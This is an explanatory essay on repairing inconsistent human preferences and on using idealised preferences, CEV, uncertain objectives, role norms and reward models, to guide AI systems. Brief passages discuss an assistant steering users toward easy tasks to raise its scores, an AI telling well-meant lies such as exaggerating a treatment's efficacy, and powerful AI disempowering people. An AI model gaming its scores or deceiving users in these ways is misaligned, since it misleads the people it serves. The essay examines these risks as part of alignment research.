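Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method in 2001 for professionals, such as doctors, who decide on behalf of their clients. Suppose a patient values full recovery at 100, living with her condition at 97 and death at 0. An operation would cure her but carries a 1% risk of death, so its expected value is 99, and she would do better to have it. But people tend to give small risks too much weight. If she treats the 1% risk as though it were 5%, the operation seems worth only 95, and she refuses. The doctor can keep the patient's values and correct only the weight she gives to the risk.

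This kind of correction is attractive because it changes how she pursues her aims but not the aims themselves. It works less well when there is no obvious mistake. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for the following week. Their choice between an apple and a chocolate bar depended on whether they were asked early or late in the afternoon. Even if the time of day shouldn't matter, that doesn't tell us which choice was the mistake. A worker might reason perfectly at both times but find chocolate more appealing when she is hungry.

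In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that preference purification has a general problem. It assumes that each person has an inner rational agent whose preferences we could recover by removing the psychological distortions around it. No plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent, so they conclude that there are no such preferences to recover.

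They suggest that economists who make preferences consistent may really be tidying data to fit a model. An economist who studies where unemployed people live has to give each person one location, even if some have two homes and others have none. That is harmless in a model of unemployment. But if the economist tidies a person's preferences in the same way, the result reflects what the model requires, and it is hard to see why it should show what is good for her.

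The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that eating a lot of sugar is bad for it, occasionally binges on sugar, and always regrets it. We can say with some confidence, without a theory about what is going on inside her, that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational.

Hausman is right about this case, but it is an easy one. The person's concern for her health, her beliefs and her regret all count against the binges, and only the binges themselves count in favour. Nora's case is harder because her feelings, choices and judgements conflict. An LSE blog post suggests that many cases are like hers. Desires for things like health and tasty food are vague, and there may be several acceptable ways to balance them. Someone who balances them slightly differently from day to day need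 not be making a mistake on any day, so the post recommends presuming that inconsistent choices are not mistakes unless we have specific reasons to think they are.

Sugden goes further and would stop judging policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Thoma (2020) replies that his criticism of purification doesn't give us enough reason to do that. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, and addresses the objection about inner rational agents, among others.

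### Rationality without an inner agent

A later defence of purification tries to explain why Hausman doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes two senses of "rational". In the procedural sense, a preference is rational if the person reached it by reasoning well. In the structural sense, which Broome developed, a person is rational if her beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she came to have them.

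Good reasoning can lead you to hold inconsistent beliefs. Suppose you believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off. A billionaire offers you a fortune, enough to save humanity, to believe that the match is on. Good reasoning might lead you to accept, if you could make yourself believe it, but your beliefs would still contradict each other.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection applies to the procedural sense, because that sense requires a process inside the person that produces the rational preferences. On the structural account, purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of the person who meets all the requirements of structural rationality and is otherwise as much like her as possible. The woman who binges intends to stay healthy, believes she has to choose fruit to do so, and believes the choice is up to her. Structural rationality requires someone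 with those three attitudes to intend to choose fruit. If we replace her intention to eat cake with an intention to eat fruit, she meets the requirement.

This avoids the inner agent, but it makes purification another form of minimal change, with the same problem. The woman's attitudes would also fit together if she gave up her intention to stay healthy instead of her intention to eat cake, and either way she changes one intention. We think the version of her that gives up cake is closer to her because her health matters more to her than cake, so "closest" depends on weights that the account doesn't provide. Nora has three structurally rational versions, one for each link in her cycle, and structural rationality doesn't make any of them closer to her than the others.

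The structural defence acknowledges that several versions may be equally close. It deals with this and other problems by combining the account with Hausman and Michael McPherson's view that preferences don't determine what is good for a person but can be good evidence of it. We decide when to trust that evidence by relying on what most people agree on about welfare, such as the importance of health and friendship.

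That may be enough for the woman who binges. But suppose a trustee breaks Nora's tie by pointing out that most people think family matters more than pay. Her preferences would then be consistent, and might even lead to a better life for her, but their order would depend partly on other people's opinions. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists should state openly which values they rely on in such cases. They consider it most important to keep the principle that a person's welfare should rest on her own point of view, and they warn that deciding in advance what welfare consists of may conflict with it.

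Purification is meant to satisfy corrected coverage, transitivity and completeness together, but not strict coverage. Whether it can do so depends on how we identify mistakes. If we require separate evidence of a mistake, such as a misread risk or a false belief, Nora may still have a cycle or a gap after we correct every mistake. If we count every cycle and gap as a mistake in itself, the ranking will be complete and transitive, but corrected coverage becomes much easier to satisfy.

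## Using idealised preferences to guide AI systems

Preference purification and the other repair methods aim to give each person one consistent ranking. CEV requires less consistency, because Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on people's improved wishes only where those wishes agree. The AI might therefore be able to leave many of the inconsistencies in those wishes unresolved.

### How CEV would work

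Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who can have one of two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help Fred wouldn't simply hand him box A. CEV extends this kind of help to everyone, in roughly four steps:

1. The AI builds a model that predicts how each person makes decisions. An accurate model of Fred predicts that he will choose box A, so prediction alone doesn't help him.
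2. It replaces the model's false beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and runs the model again. The modelled Fred now chooses box B.
3. It lets the model reflect, with more time, more arguments and a better understanding of itself. It also takes account of the person Fred wishes he were. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the plan would horrify him once his hatred faded, the AI doesn't count the murder among his wishes.
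4. It compares everyone's extrapolated wishes and acts where they agree.

In the fourth step, a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. A wish has less influence if it is hard to predict (Yudkowsky calls this *spread*), if it contradicts itself (*muddle*), or if the AI would struggle to explain it to the person as she is now (*distance*).

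These discounts are larger for reasons to do something than for reasons not to. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

The outcome depends heavily on how the AI combines people's wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's later version of the proposal, mentions Bostrom's parliament as one model. In the original version of that model, if the members fail to reach a deal, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose a good future has a value of 1, and 1% of members would create a future with a value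 of −100. For everyone else, failing to agree then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would give the 1% almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky accepted the objection, which applies even if every member has complete and transitive preferences.

### Defining value and estimating it

CEV needs some account of what each individual would want, so it faces many of the objections to full-information theories. Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that it can survive some of them because it is meant to estimate what people value, not define it. A definition has to give a clear answer in every case, but an estimate can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

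For example, the members of a parliament of Noras may misjudge lives they haven't led. Those errors might rule out using the parliament to define Nora's good, but if an AI uses it to estimate her good, they matter only if they are large enough to make the AI do something bad.

If a definition of Nora's good doesn't rank two jobs, neither is better for her and they aren't equally good. But if an estimate of her good doesn't rank them, the AI may just lack evidence, and it can look for more.

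But an estimate has to be an estimate of something, and Yudkowsky seems to want extrapolated wishes to be both the estimate and the thing estimated. According to Arbital, CEV corresponds to a theory of ethics on which asking what is right amounts to asking what an idealised version of oneself would want. Anyone who accepts that theory still has to answer the objections to the definition. A designer could use CEV without accepting the theory, but would then need another view about what CEV estimates.

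### Getting a coherent goal from a messy model

In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, Yudkowsky compares the problem of guiding an AI to that of writing a chess program. The programmer needs a test that a computer can apply, such as whether a position is checkmate, rather than an instruction to make good moves. With unlimited computing power, the program could then search every possible game and play perfectly, and with less power it could approximate perfect play. Theories of idealised advisers appeal to him because they suggest things an AI could do to a model of a person, such as adding knowledge or letting it think for longer.

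Yudkowsky thinks predicting people's decisions is straightforward in principle. He expects most of the difficulty to come afterwards, in extracting a coherent utility function from a messy model of a person. That would take more than correcting some of the person's beliefs or assuming they know everything.

Fred's case hides this difficulty because his belief about the box is easy to separate from his wish for a diamond. Nora's fear for her mother is harder to classify. It may come from a false belief about how ill her mother is, or it may be part of caring about her. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also implies that even a model that predicted every choice Nora would ever make could fit many different accounts of what she wants. The first step of CEV could therefore succeed completely without determining what the AI should hold fixed in the second.

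### How much consistency CEV needs

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't require people's preferences to be complete. Suppose an AI finds that nearly everyone would, on reflection, not want to be turned into paperclips, but that their preferences about pizza toppings vary widely. According to Arbital, the AI should protect people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. Where people's wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet, Yudkowsky would have the AI keep their options open and wait.

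Arbital recommends rethinking the method of extrapolation if the AI finds no agreement about anything, even paperclips. Designers could abuse this advice by trying one method after another until they got the answer they expected. The entry itself warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

CEV doesn't strictly require transitivity either. A cycle is a kind of muddle, so it weakens the influence of the preferences in it, but nobody has to repair them first. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and suggests several ways to help. For Nora, the AI could find out which job she would take if she could choose from all three at once, estimate which she would enjoy most, or leave the choice to her. It could also work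 out what she would ask it to do if she learned about her cycle. If her request depended heavily on how the AI explained the cycle, it should use one of the other methods instead. These methods don't need a full ranking, although they may favour different jobs.

CEV does need some form of corrected coverage. Before using one of Fred's desires, the AI would check whether he wants that desire to count. A person's own meta-preferences would then determine which desires are errors, so Nora's wish about pay would weaken her preference for the city job. This rule works less well for someone whose meta-preferences conflict.

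However, an AI can't always avoid taking sides where wishes diverge. If all three of Nora's offers expire on Friday, the AI could try to extend the deadlines, but it would have to decide how much of her money to spend or how much of the employers' goodwill to risk. Similarly, if people disagree about whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, leaving the valley alone is what one side wants. Yudkowsky's comment that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function would imply that the AI must settle such comparisons itself, even if nobody's wishes do. Those who reject the coherence theorems can allow the AI's own preferences to be incomplete.

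### Building uncertainty into the objective

Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems with power over people's lives should have such gaps. The argument starts from theorems in ethics, including several by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them concerns populations like these:

| Population | Who is in it | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
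| First | 1,000 people | 100 each |
| Second | The same 1,000 people and a million others | 101 for the 1,000, 1 for the others |
| Third | As many people as in the second | 2 each |
| Fourth | As many people as in the second | 3 each |

A welfare of 1, 2 or 3 means a life barely worth living. The second population seems no worse than the first, because the original people are better off and the extra lives are worth living. The third seems at least as good as the second, because its welfare is equally distributed and the total is higher. The fourth is better than the third, because everyone is better off. Yet the first seems at least as good as the fourth, where no life is more than barely worth living. These four judgements form a cycle, and one of them is a strict preference, so no complete and transitive ranking can fit them all.

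An AI that learns its objective from people who find all four judgements compelling will still learn the cycle. Designers could reject one of the judgements, but Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which one to reject. The alternative is to make the AI's objective uncertain.

One way to do this is with a partial order. Eckersley proves that an AI must leave at least two steps of any such cycle unranked. We can see why from Nora's jobs. If the AI leaves only the job abroad and the one in her mother's town unranked, it still ranks abroad above the city and the city above her mother's town, so by transitivity it must rank abroad above her mother's town. It could instead keep only her preference for abroad over the city and leave her mother's town unranked against both. That would rule out the city job, but the AI could equally have kept either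 of her other preferences. To avoid an arbitrary choice, it would have to leave all three jobs unranked.

The other way is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every strict ranking contradicts at least one judgement in a cycle, so the probabilities that each judgement is wrong must add up to at least 100%. In Nora's cycle, at least one judgement therefore has at least a one in three chance of being wrong. In the series of fifty pains, an AI could be 98% confident of every judgement and still know that at least one was false. This may help explain why people find each of those judgements so convincing.

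The AI still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next most likely by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. If each of Nora's jobs were equally likely to be best, the AI would ask. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems with uncertain objectives would be much less inclined to disempower people than systems that were certain of their objectives.

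The theorems show that nobody can accept all four judgements about populations and still have a complete and transitive ranking, but they leave open whether informed people would go on accepting all four. If reflection led everyone to give up the same judgement, an AI guided by idealised preferences wouldn't need to leave its ranking of populations incomplete.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also want AI systems to respect gaps in people's preferences, but they think preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of which job Nora prefers doesn't tell an AI how to advise her about a new one. They describe choice in three stages. Nora evaluates each job by separate standards, such as interest and pay, then weighs those standards against each other as far as she can,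 and then decides. The second stage may leave some jobs unranked.

They think it is far from clear how anyone could put CEV into practice. They propose that each AI should meet the standards of its role, so a general assistant should be a good assistant. When Nora faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps her understand it without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm others.

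Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a use for gaps in the assistant's own preferences. An assistant that earns higher scores on easy tasks than on hard ones, and compares scores across tasks, has a reason to steer Nora towards easy requests. It has no such reason if it compares outcomes only within a given sequence of tasks and has a preference gap between sequences. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

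This approach suits Nora, who can make her own decision once she has good advice. But someone has to set the standards for each role. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of nurses, who may focus on holistic care, and physicians, who may focus on accurate diagnosis. An AI that served both would need standards acceptable to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate these standards, but negotiators can be misinformed too. One justification they offer for giving copyright holders a veto over the copying of their work is that everyone might prefer this policy on reflection, once they understood its costs and benefits. This appeals to idealised preferences, though about rules rather than how to live.

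Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the view, which they associate with CEV, that a society has a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. In their account, people who want different things live together because they have ways of settling conflicts. CEV can accommodate much disagreement, since the AI leaves alone whatever people don't agree on. But their worry that one group will impose its values on others is still serious, because an AI that overestimated agreement would do that in the name of everyone's better selves.

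### Imposing transitivity

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should make people's recorded preferences more orderly by building rational axioms into AI systems. Their reason is that people are fairly good at recognising these axioms but rather bad at following them. After each answer, the AI infers every preference that follows by transitivity and doesn't ask about those pairs. It might then rank twenty options with sixty or seventy questions instead of asking about all 190 pairs.

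The method prevents cycles by never letting people express them. Like the transitivity rule in the Ohio experiment, it would fill in Nora's third comparison from her first two, so the order of the questions would decide which job ranked first. Rodemann and colleagues say that people often break transitivity because they lose track of the options. That fits the participants in Ohio who corrected their cycles, but not the people in Bonn who rejected transitivity and kept breaking it. The AI could at least show Nora what it had inferred and let her object.

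Partial orders that keep only unanimous comparisons have been criticised for discarding information about how strongly people feel. An AI could recover some of this information from clues people give while answering questions.

Their paper includes an experiment on text from GPT2-XL, an older language model. One method of generating text scored higher on resemblance to human writing, and another scored higher on a measure combining coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second method's text for coherence 66% of the time and for fluency 59% of the time. So an AI can serve people better by following a principle than by imitating what they do. But the experiment used people's observed preferences to decide which text was better, and it didn't test transitivity.

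### A floor that no wish may override

Like proponents of CEV, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that an AI should aim at something better than people's present preferences. But they say it must also competently solve the user's real problem while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Within these requirements, it can adapt to people's different values. They give no weight to a wish that conflicts with the requirements, even if an idealised person would have it.

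Unlike an AI following CEV, an AI with this floor would not tell well-meant lies even if idealised people would approve of them. For example, it would not exaggerate how well a treatment works, although patients may follow the treatment more faithfully if it did. The floor doesn't help to rank Nora's jobs, since all three are lawful, but it would prevent an AI from breaking the tie by exaggerating her mother's illness.

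Kazeev and Phan argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. They add that CEV already relies on accuracy and competence when it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought better. This supports a strong presumption in favour of the floor but doesn't make it non-negotiable. If a lie really would serve everyone's goals, the usefulness of honesty is no longer a reason against it. Perhaps a better justification is that an AI could be wrong about what idealised people would approve of, and a fixed rule limits the damage.

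The floor is also slightly flexible in practice. Kazeev and Phan accept that users will abandon an assistant that is too strict, so they would let an assistant write a persuasive sales pitch as long as it doesn't invent a testimonial.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

A defender of CEV can object that the people who choose the floor, the roles or the axioms may be wrong. In an example from Arbital, ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to give it a way to correct their values, and we may be making mistakes that will look just as bad to our descendants. A short list of constraints carries less of this risk than a long list of values, but it still carries some.

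Arbital also argues that people who disagree about values might agree on a procedure. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can both accept that an AI should settle the question by weighing the evidence. But an electron's mass doesn't depend on what the scientists think, while subjectivists hold that values do depend on people's attitudes, which weakens the comparison. People may also reject a procedure that they expect to favour their opponents. Even so, Alice would find it hard to persuade strangers that the AI should extrapolate her wishes and ignore Bob's, so including everyone is a natural compromise.

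Defenders of CEV needn't recommend it for today's AI systems. Arbital presents it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI, and only if the builders are very confident they can align it with a complicated target. It says their first such AI should carry out limited tasks. Today's assistants could therefore follow the norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, and people could decide later what a much more powerful system should do.

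### Reward models and cyclic judgements

AI companies already train chatbots on human comparisons, often by way of a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a single score. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

If a reward model gives two options equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the differences matter, so adding ten to every score does not change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons and warns against reading its scores as absolute utilities.

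*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these training methods, lists cycles among the ways human judgements violate the model. Suppose raters comparing three answers split as the three idealised Noras do, with two thirds preferring A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. To match the first two figures, the model would have to score A 0.69 points above B and B 0.69 points above C. It would then predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. If every pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

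In practice, raters compare some pairs more often than others. If they compare A with B and B with C ten times as often as they compare C with A, the best fit puts A first. A different mix of questions would put B or C first, even if the raters' opinions stayed the same.

Newer designs that combine several scores have the same limitation, according to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), because they still reduce those scores to one number for the final decision. Models that compare answers in pairs can represent cycles, but they may need 4,950 comparisons to rank 100 answers, while a reward model needs 100 scores. Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game between two players and looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, that means giving each answer a third of the time. A chatbot can vary its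 answers like this, but doing so wouldn't settle which job Nora should take, since she can take only one.

Disagreement between raters causes problems even without a cycle. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Nobody ranks B last in the first case or A last in the second, but if each rater compares only one pair, we can't tell from the data which case we have. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that paired comparisons can't identify such a mixture of raters, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that training on several people's pooled comparisons is equivalent to a Borda count, so adding an inferior answer can change which answer comes first.

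The mathematics applies to both idealised and actual preferences. If Nora's preferences among jobs still formed a cycle after full information and careful thought, giving each job a single score would hide it. But we can learn little from the human data about whether they would. Raters typically judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, not what they want for their own lives. Their pooled judgements can also form a cycle even when each rater's own judgements are consistent.

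### Predicting what people would think after reflection

An AI that could predict people's considered views would come closer to CEV than a reward model does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as reasoners with limited time, adding a formal account of how they should weigh reasons, and inferring what they would want if they thought harder. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and they regard it as only a partial solution. The proposal doesn't specify what an AI should do when someone's informed preferences change because she has become a different sort of person.

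To test such a system, researchers could record its forecasts, give people information and time to think, and see whether the forecasts came true. The system would have to do better than predicting that nobody changes her mind. That prediction would have been right 98% of the time for the choices in the retirement survey that were already consistent, but only 57% of the time in the experiment on Savage's principle, so choices like the experiment's would be a much better test.

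Even there, a correct forecast would show only where one course of reflection leads. If Nora's conclusion depends on whether she thinks about her work or her family first, the AI would need to predict a range of conclusions and how likely each one is. Preferences may also depend on the setting. Rodemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people's preferences in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. If a system predicted both sets perfectly, its designers would still have to decide which one it should act on.
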